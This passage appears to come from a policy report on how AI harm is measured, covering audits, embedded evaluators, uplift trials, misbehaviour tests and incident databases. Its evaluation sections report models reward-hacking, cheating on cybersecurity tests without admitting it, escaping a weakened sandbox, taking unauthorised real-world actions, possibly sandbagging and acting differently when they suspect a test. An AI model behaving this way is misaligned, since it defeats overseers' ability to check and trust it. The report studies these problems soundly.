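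Incidents that do cause harm fall under Section 15, which contains a separate duty to report them to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* describe the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole Act. The statute's wording is narrower, though a later clause makes the audit's scope slightly less clear. It says that a federal law can substitute for the Illinois rules only if it requires audits that also cover incident reporting, so the legislators may have meant their own audit to cover it too. In that case, the auditor would check whether the company filed its reports on time, which is still a check of compliance. The state's annual summary of incidents, starting in 2029, is more likely to contain numbers.

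Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A framework that covered only these risks could satisfy the law, and an auditor who followed it would have no reason to look at harms that affect people one at a time.

The narrow scope is a deliberate first step. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts it because experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, but urges other states to set real standards for what a framework must contain. It also warns that auditors can do little with vague commitments, such as a promise that the company "may" consult outside experts, though an auditor would still help the public by listing them.

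### Outsiders with desks inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI acted before 2028. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors.

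METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's permission. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic may ask for cuts only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the cut was justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

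These publication terms affect what readers can infer when an evaluator publishes no criticism. If METR is free to criticise Anthropic and does not, that is some evidence that it found nothing serious. But when an evaluator needs permission to publish, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no serious problems or was prevented from reporting them.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a defined task:

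- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they are investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect it.
- Transluce is spending six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
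- METR is running two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour).
- Goodfire is analysing models while they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it discovers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to source code, training data, unreleased versions of models and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. That is far more than a reader of model cards gets. Critics think it is still less than OpenAI promised in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would get "employee-like access".

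Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the objections of Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. At Apollo, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list gets in touch, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to use that route. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but also thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. (Mowshowitz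 is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

Assessors in both programmes go beyond checking paperwork to study what models do and whether the company would notice if a model misbehaved. They can therefore produce measures of behaviour that outsiders could not get before. METR is free to write about incidents at Anthropic, so its work might also cover harm that has occurred. But the tasks OpenAI has announced cover training runs and test suites, and none of them includes finding out what happened to people outside the company.

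### Two audits that are already compulsory

New York City and the European Union have more experience with compulsory audits, though of different technologies. New York's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share of the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is

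42% ÷ 60% = 0.70.

American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. But New York's law sets no minimum, and an employer with a poor ratio can publish it and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The researchers could not tell how many employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report could mean that an employer is ignoring the law, thinks its tool is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

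Of all the audits described here, this one comes closest to measuring an effect on people. When the auditor uses an employer's real records, the ratio describes what happened to actual applicants, but only at one step. The auditor does not find out whether the tool rejected good candidates, who eventually got the job, or what happened to those turned away. A tool that picked people at random would score close to a perfect 1.0. Yearly ratios also cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination, particularly when so few employers publish them.

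The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Homewood and colleagues note that the Big Four accounting firms carry out these audits. The auditors give a separate verdict on each legal duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion can result from anything from a slow complaints form to a serious failure to protect children. The first reports appeared in late 2024, and several platforms received negative opinions.

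These audits have a wider scope than the one in Illinois. Platforms have to assess the risks their services pose to children, elections and public health, among other things, and take effective measures against them. The auditor has to judge whether they did. A thorough auditor could turn this into an adequacy review, but the verdict is about whether the platform met its duty. The auditor does not have to measure whether teenagers were less distressed or voters better informed after a platform made changes. Neither New York's audits nor Europe's have shown how much harm they prevent.

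### Who pays the auditor?

So far the auditor has been honest. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks the market would make that unlikely. His target is a proposal by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, under which governments would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private organisations to certify developers. A certified developer would gain partial protection from lawsuits. (California's SB 813 took up a similar idea.)

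Scholl compares these certifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a competitor that might give it one. Inflating ratings made commercial sense because an agency that refused lost business at once, while the penalty for an inflated rating might come a decade later, if at all, and would be too small to threaten the agency's survival. The agencies had government approval, as Fathom's certifiers would.

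Scholl also sees customers as a weak safeguard. Home buyers want strict fire rules because a fire could hurt them, but AI customers may prefer a developer with a lenient certifier, because lenient checks get products out faster and most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people.

AI certification is harder to check than credit ratings, which anyone could compare with the defaults that eventually occurred. Under Fathom's proposal, certifiers would lose their licences if they failed to achieve the government's outcomes. But if the outcome is the absence of a catastrophe, careless and careful certifiers will have the same record until a catastrophe occurs.

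Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits can become rubber stamps and propose several protections. They say an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but they admit this is not enough, because an auditor may still want next year's contract. They also want auditors to hold no direct stake in the company they audit and to avoid relying on one client for too much of their income (other professions set the limit at 10 or 15% of annual fees). People who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on the same company. For AAL-3 and above, the money would have to come from a source other than the audited company, such as an insurer, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator.

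Insurers are attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on which payment scheme works best, and they recommend none. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is one of the few experiments on the question. Scholl mentions assigning auditors at random, which would stop companies shopping around, but notes that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's scheme innovative. Losing that competition is a problem for Fathom, but a government that only wanted honest audits could accept it.

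Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. SB 315 does not create such a body. It forbids financial interests between auditor and developer and bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor and can switch to another the next year, so Scholl's objection still largely applies.

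Money is only one source of dependence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and too many personal connections with the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the details, and METR's right to publish without approval answers part of the complaint. But that right does not let METR stop a release or stay on if Anthropic wants it gone. Perhaps a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of the most advanced models, so a strict ban on friendships would leave few qualified assessors.

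### What an auditor would need to find harm

Better pay and more independence would make an auditor's verdict on procedures more reliable, but the auditor would need different evidence to report on harm. The company already has some of this evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors information about past incidents at AAL-2. The raw log would be more useful than a list of what managers decided to report, because the auditor could check it for near misses and downgraded cases. The auditor would also need the number of users or conversations over the same period, since twice as many incidents among ten times as many users could be an improvement.

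A company knows whom it banned for misuse and why, but its records usually end with the ban. An auditor who counted bans without asking what the customers did next would record the Malian surveillance case as a success, even though the surveillance could continue.

User complaints would show auditors harms that the company never looked for. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover emotional dependence on AI and the encouragement of self-harm, which the Californian and New York laws leave out. People are more likely to describe such experiences to customer support than to trigger a biological filter. But complaints come from users and those close to them. The people whose SIM cards the Malian system tracks have no Claude account, and most presumably don't know the system exists.

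To find out whether people were harmed, an investigator would have to contact those who reported harm, with their consent, or match the company's records against police files, court cases or hospital data. The investigator would then have to judge whether the same harm would have happened without the model. This work is closer to public health research than to accounting. An auditor hired under SB 315 has a right to see only the materials reasonably necessary to check compliance.

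Companies also have a reason not to collect such evidence. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew of potential harm and failed to respond could help prove negligence in court. A developer that never follows up on its incidents creates no such record, and an auditor checking compliance would have no reason to fault it unless its framework had promised one.

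## Do documented evaluations say how much harm a model will do?

Developers publish test results with most of their major models. These results are better evidence of danger than a policy document, because they come from trying the model. But a score only describes what happened in the test. There are several more steps between a test result and harm, and most evaluations give evidence about only one or two of them.

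### From a score to an injury

Suppose some people want to use a model to carry out attacks. The harm to expect from them in a year is roughly a product:

attempts × chance the model can help × chance the safeguards fail × chance the attempt succeeds × damage per success

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. To take invented numbers, imagine that 20 people a year try, the model can help half of them, the safeguards fail for a tenth of those, and 2% of the people who get help succeed. The number of successful attacks a year is then

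20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02,

or one every 50 years. If each attack injures 100 people, the average is two injuries a year. A new model that could help all 20 people would double that figure, and a good capability test might reveal the change. The figure would also double if 40 people tried instead of 20, but no test of the model would reveal that.

This is also the total harm from attacks that involve the model, which is more than the harm the model adds. Some of the attackers might have succeeded without it, so an estimate of added harm has to subtract their attacks. Much the same reasoning applies when the danger is a model misbehaving on its own, with opportunities to misbehave in place of attempted attacks.

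| Step | Capability test | Safeguard test | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, since researchers recruit the participants |
| The model can help | What the model knows or can do | Little | Whether people do better with it |
| The safeguards fail | Nothing | How often testers get through | Something, if the safeguards are on |
| The attempt succeeds | Nothing | Nothing | Something, for the tasks in the trial |
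| Damage follows | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The number of attempts and the damage a successful attempt does have to come from other sources, such as crime records or the expert estimates in a numerical risk model.

Test results can also mislead. Developers often report how many harmful requests a model refuses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations. For example, a model can refuse a question and then answer it after the user rephrases it for half an hour, which a refusal rate based only on opening questions would miss.

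### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift trials cover more of the chain than other evaluations. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public one in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

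Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and no instructions beyond safety training. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

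Four people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would finish without AI, plausibly anywhere from about 16 to 172 would finish with it.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

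The participants' partial progress suggests that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

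Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.025). But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, because companies and governments may base decisions on them. By that standard, this trial did not establish that AI helped.

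Much of the difficulty seems to have been practical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices would have had trouble spotting these errors.

### Better answers on a screen

Novices gained much more from AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. With AI, novices were 4.16 times more accurate than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who didn't have AI on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted. Most participants (89.6%) said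 they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the trials also differed in participants, measures and time limits. If the review is right, a written biology test will tend to overstate what a novice could do in the lab. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did when using them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them.

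In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with or without an unreleased model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, and the improvement was smallest for biological weapons.

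The experts also estimated how likely each plan was to work. For the model-assisted radiological plans, their lowest average estimate of the chance of successfully releasing the material was 23%. This figure assumes that someone has already decided to carry out the plan, so it is not the probability of an attack. The experts based it on the written plans alone, because nobody could ethically test the plans by carrying them out.

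### What the trials imply about attacks

The number of attacks depends on how many people attempt one and whether they can complete every task involved. If a trial finds that AI makes people four times as likely to succeed at one task, attacks may not increase fourfold, because a different task may be what stops attackers, and they won't increase at all if nobody tries. In the laboratory trial, participants practised the tasks separately, and Hong and colleagues supplied the room, equipment and reagents. A real attacker would have to obtain all of these without attracting attention, join the steps together and then turn a virus into a weapon.

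A null result is no more conclusive. Hong and colleagues tested novices using models from mid-2025, and warn against treating the result as a worst case. A trained biologist might ask better questions and spot errors that novices missed, and newer models may make fewer errors. But the participants used versions without the safety classifiers that an ordinary customer would have to get past.

We therefore learn most from these trials about whether a model removes a particular obstacle. Forecasting attacks also requires evidence about how many people are trying to overcome that obstacle and what other obstacles they face.

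### How often do models cheat?

Other evaluations measure whether models behave badly without anyone asking them to. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates across 25 scenarios:

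| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, whereas most public safety data comes from developers. The differences between models are large enough to matter to anyone choosing one. Even the low cheating rates are not negligible, because agents get many chances to cheat each day, as Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At a rate of 0.8%, a company's agents would cheat 80 times a day if they had 10,000 chances.

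But that calculation holds only if ordinary work is as tempting as the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's test, but both figures may be accurate because the tests offer different opportunities to cheat. The rate in a customer's work could be higher or lower than both.

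A cheating rate also gives equal weight to trivial and dangerous shortcuts. An agent might waste someone's money by faking a drawing, or get people killed by faking the safety check on a chemical plant. To estimate harm, we would need to know which tasks people give the model and whether anyone checks its work.

Anthropic's sandbox tests look at a more specific kind of misconduct. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that is supposed to keep an agent away from everything outside it, and Anthropic deliberately weakened this one to see what its models would do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, a November 2026 article in Help Net Security, reports how often they used files or credentials from outside:

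- Claude Mythos 5: 39% of scenarios
- Claude Opus 5.5: 3.3%
- Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1%

This looks like a great improvement in behaviour, but we cannot tell from it how much damage a model would have done with what it took, or how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses. The newer models also may not behave this well when nobody is testing them.

### When the model suspects a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

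Considering the possibility is not the same as being convinced of it, and a model could suspect a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would. But if suspicion does change its behaviour, a test in which it is nearly always suspicious will be a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the test will find a rate of

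0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%.

If it is suspicious in only 10% of ordinary use, the rate there will be

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18%.

These rates are invented, but they show how a test run honestly and carefully could be wrong by a factor of ten. Running more of the same tests would measure the 1.8% more precisely without correcting the error. Evaluators would need to make the tests harder to recognise, or find out how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

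Anthropic has published part of the second kind of evidence. It uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can trust the test results less but can't correct them.

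In nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Either could also explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox results.

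Awareness can distort capability tests too. Anthropic has warned that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, to seem less dangerous than it is (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Cheating can instead make a model look more capable than it is, and AISI found that all five models it examined cheated on cybersecurity evaluations (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the model sandbagged or cheated.

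Behavioural tests still provide some evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings, but he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of some long-term goal. Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, because it shows that the model is capable of behaving that way even if it suspected it was being tested.

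Developers could rely more on monitoring models after release, but AISI sees problems with that too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Is it the right measurement?

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, approached these problems through measurement theory. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A virology quiz would be reliable but not valid if it gave a model the same score every time but poorly predicted whether a novice could grow a virus with the model's help.

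In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), Kasirzadeh treats a safety framework as an instrument for measuring something nobody can observe directly, the risk of catastrophe. The framework takes in test results and other evidence and gives a verdict on how dangerous the model is. Kasirzadeh raises several objections:

- Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, depends on the skill of the attackers, who cannot try everything.
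- Companies do not justify the death tolls and damage figures they use to define a catastrophe.
- Someone could combine several models that each pass their tests and do something dangerous with them together.
- A model might contribute to a disaster indirectly, for example by worsening an international conflict.

Kasirzadeh wrote about the first version of Anthropic's policy, which has changed a great deal since, but the objections are mostly about the method and still apply. Zhang and colleagues partly answered the objection about combinations by letting participants use several models at once. A developer testing its own model before release would not normally do this.

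The result of Amazon's trial depended heavily on the choice of measure. Gupta and colleagues counted a model as giving expert-level instruction if experts rated at least 10% of a sample that highly, and the model met this threshold in all four weapon domains. It met the threshold for materially improving people's plans only for radiological weapons. The researchers chose the 10% figure after discussions with experts, which is reasonable, but nobody has shown that harm becomes likely at that point.

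Evaluations can also be unreliable, because graders of the same responses can disagree widely about how many are harmful. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one assessment found 40% of responses harmful and another found none.

Researchers who study everyday harms from AI have had a similar problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, reviewed 791 measures from 257 papers on whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. More than half of the measures assessed the model itself and 43% assessed its output, with some overlap. Only a quarter covered how people interacted with the results. Many measures had little connection to where people experience harm, and few papers explained what score should lead a developer to change or withdraw a system.

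A lender, for example, could measure whether its model approves the same share of men and women. That might reveal discrimination, but it would not show what happened to the people who were refused, such as whether they found another loan or lost their homes. Most of the papers date from 2017 to 2023 and do not cover the evaluations that safety frameworks now use for catastrophic risk. But researchers struggled to connect scores to harm even where the harm was common enough to study.

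### The case for early warnings

Evaluators can reply that tests, like the frameworks that rely on them, are meant to prompt action before anyone is hurt. Patricia Paskov, who directs standards at Brundage's institute AVERI, described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a company decides whether to release a model. Tests can be useful for this purpose even if they can't predict how much harm a model will do.

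For example, after Amazon found the improvement in its radiological evaluation, it trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters before release. When the researchers repeated the evaluation, the model no longer crossed their thresholds. The evaluation gave the company a specific problem to fix, which is a better reason to run one than the claim that it measures harm.

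Some warnings may be wrong, and some fixes may not work. Amazon aimed its fix at the weaknesses its evaluation had found and then used the same framework to check the result, so the second test provides less evidence about weaknesses the first one missed. A false alarm might also lead a company to withhold a useful model or block legitimate research. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

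An evaluation also has to finish early enough to serve as a warning. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. Amazon ran a large trial before release, but an outsider with four days has to rely mainly on quicker tests, which cover fewer of the steps between a model and an attack.

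## How is harm that has already happened counted?

Because tests stop before anyone is harmed, another approach is to count harms that have already happened. Two public databases do this for AI, mostly from news reports, and both show steep increases. One of them, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Many of these incidents are serious, and counting them comes closer to measuring outcomes than grading a framework or testing a model does. But the count also rises when more people use AI or more journalists write about it, so an increase doesn't by itself show that AI has become more dangerous.

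### Two collections of news reports

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. Human editors check each one against the database's definition of an incident, which is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Each incident gets a number. The *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page listed number 1697 in September 2026, so the total was probably close to 1,700.

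The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the counting and includes a wider range of events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

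That total is much larger than the number of people or organisations known to have suffered harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined the monitor in spring 2026 and found that more than a third of its entries (5,312 of 14,530) were hazards. The hazards dated 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could crash the price of gold and property, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

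The monitor also counts some events more than once. It collects articles about an event for four days, and a later story is likely to become a new entry. Coverage of lawsuits and anniversaries can therefore cause one death to be counted as several incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

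Even the total number of entries can fall. The OECD page showed 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September 2026, but 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. The page gave no reason, though merging duplicates would lower the total. Duplicates become a bigger problem when collections are combined. *Wenn KI versagt*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, describes a new register that combines 25,824 records from seven collections, including both of these databases, and warns that several records may describe the same event.

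### What the databases miss

Both databases probably miss most harm, even though they count some events twice. Before a case can appear, someone has to notice the harm, realise that AI was involved, keep a record, and tell a reporter or submit the case to the database. The report then has to be picked up and accepted as within the database's scope. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these six steps, one in 64 would appear in the database.

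The cases recorded in databases are not typical. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a fatal robotaxi crash or a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media, especially in English. They think it would probably miss a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, because no single applicant would have the resources to pursue the case and no journalist would report it.

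Incident counts also depend on what interests editors. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, at least 15 of them concerning Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of faked election videos there prompted a search through earlier local coverage. The search preserved cases that the international press had ignored, but it doesn't show that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI harm. The 148 additions also include a wrongful arrest from 2021 but leave out several late-July developments involving AI agents, which missed the cutoff.

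A count also gives a fake celebrity photograph the same weight as a death, and sorting the cases by severity helps with this. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate each case in the AI Incident Database from negligible to catastrophic on 13 kinds of harm. But the ratings can't correct for missing cases, and they leave out harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

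The number of recorded incidents is roughly a product:

uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

The first term is exposure, the second is how dangerous each use is, and the third is reporting. A count can rise because any one of them rises. It can even rise while AI becomes safer, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
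| Harms per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |

The number of recorded incidents doubles, even though each use is half as dangerous and the same number of people are harmed. Someone who saw only the incident count might call for urgent action against a technology whose safeguards were working.

The OECD partly corrects for growing media interest in AI by comparing reported incidents with all news about AI. The number of incidents has risen, but their share of AI news has fallen, which suggests that some of the increase reflects that growing interest. The falling share doesn't show whether each use of AI has become safer, because the volume of AI news is a poor guide to how much people use AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sensibly describes its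 findings as patterns of media coverage.

Calculating a rate of harm requires a figure for exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that the lack of such figures is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. For deepfakes, exposure could be the number of fake videos made, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake video could do damage. Nobody records any of these. Mengesha and colleagues' method, from a project Santoro advised, is an attempt to calculate rates with the data that exist.

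### Asking a question that has a rate for an answer

Mengesha and colleagues replace a broad question, such as whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous, with a narrow one that must specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and what period it covers. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how much each grew.

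For either estimate, they prefer an authoritative record, such as compulsory crash reports. If there isn't one, they combine partial sources, and if those are too weak they ask experts for a plausible range. If even the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. Otherwise, the two trends place the problem in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
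|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A problem described as "mitigating" can still cause more harm in total. If a product becomes twice as safe but five times as many people use it, more people will suffer harm.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event they count is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public source records how often this happens, so Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate in three steps:

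1. They combined published figures for ChatGPT's users, the American share of those users (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million users by December, that is roughly 1.3 million people a week worldwide. Mengesha and colleagues applied the percentage to American users of every chatbot, in both years.
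3. OpenAI also published test results on how well its models handled such conversations. From these, they assumed that 60% of the conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Adding up the months gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
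| Share that went badly | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

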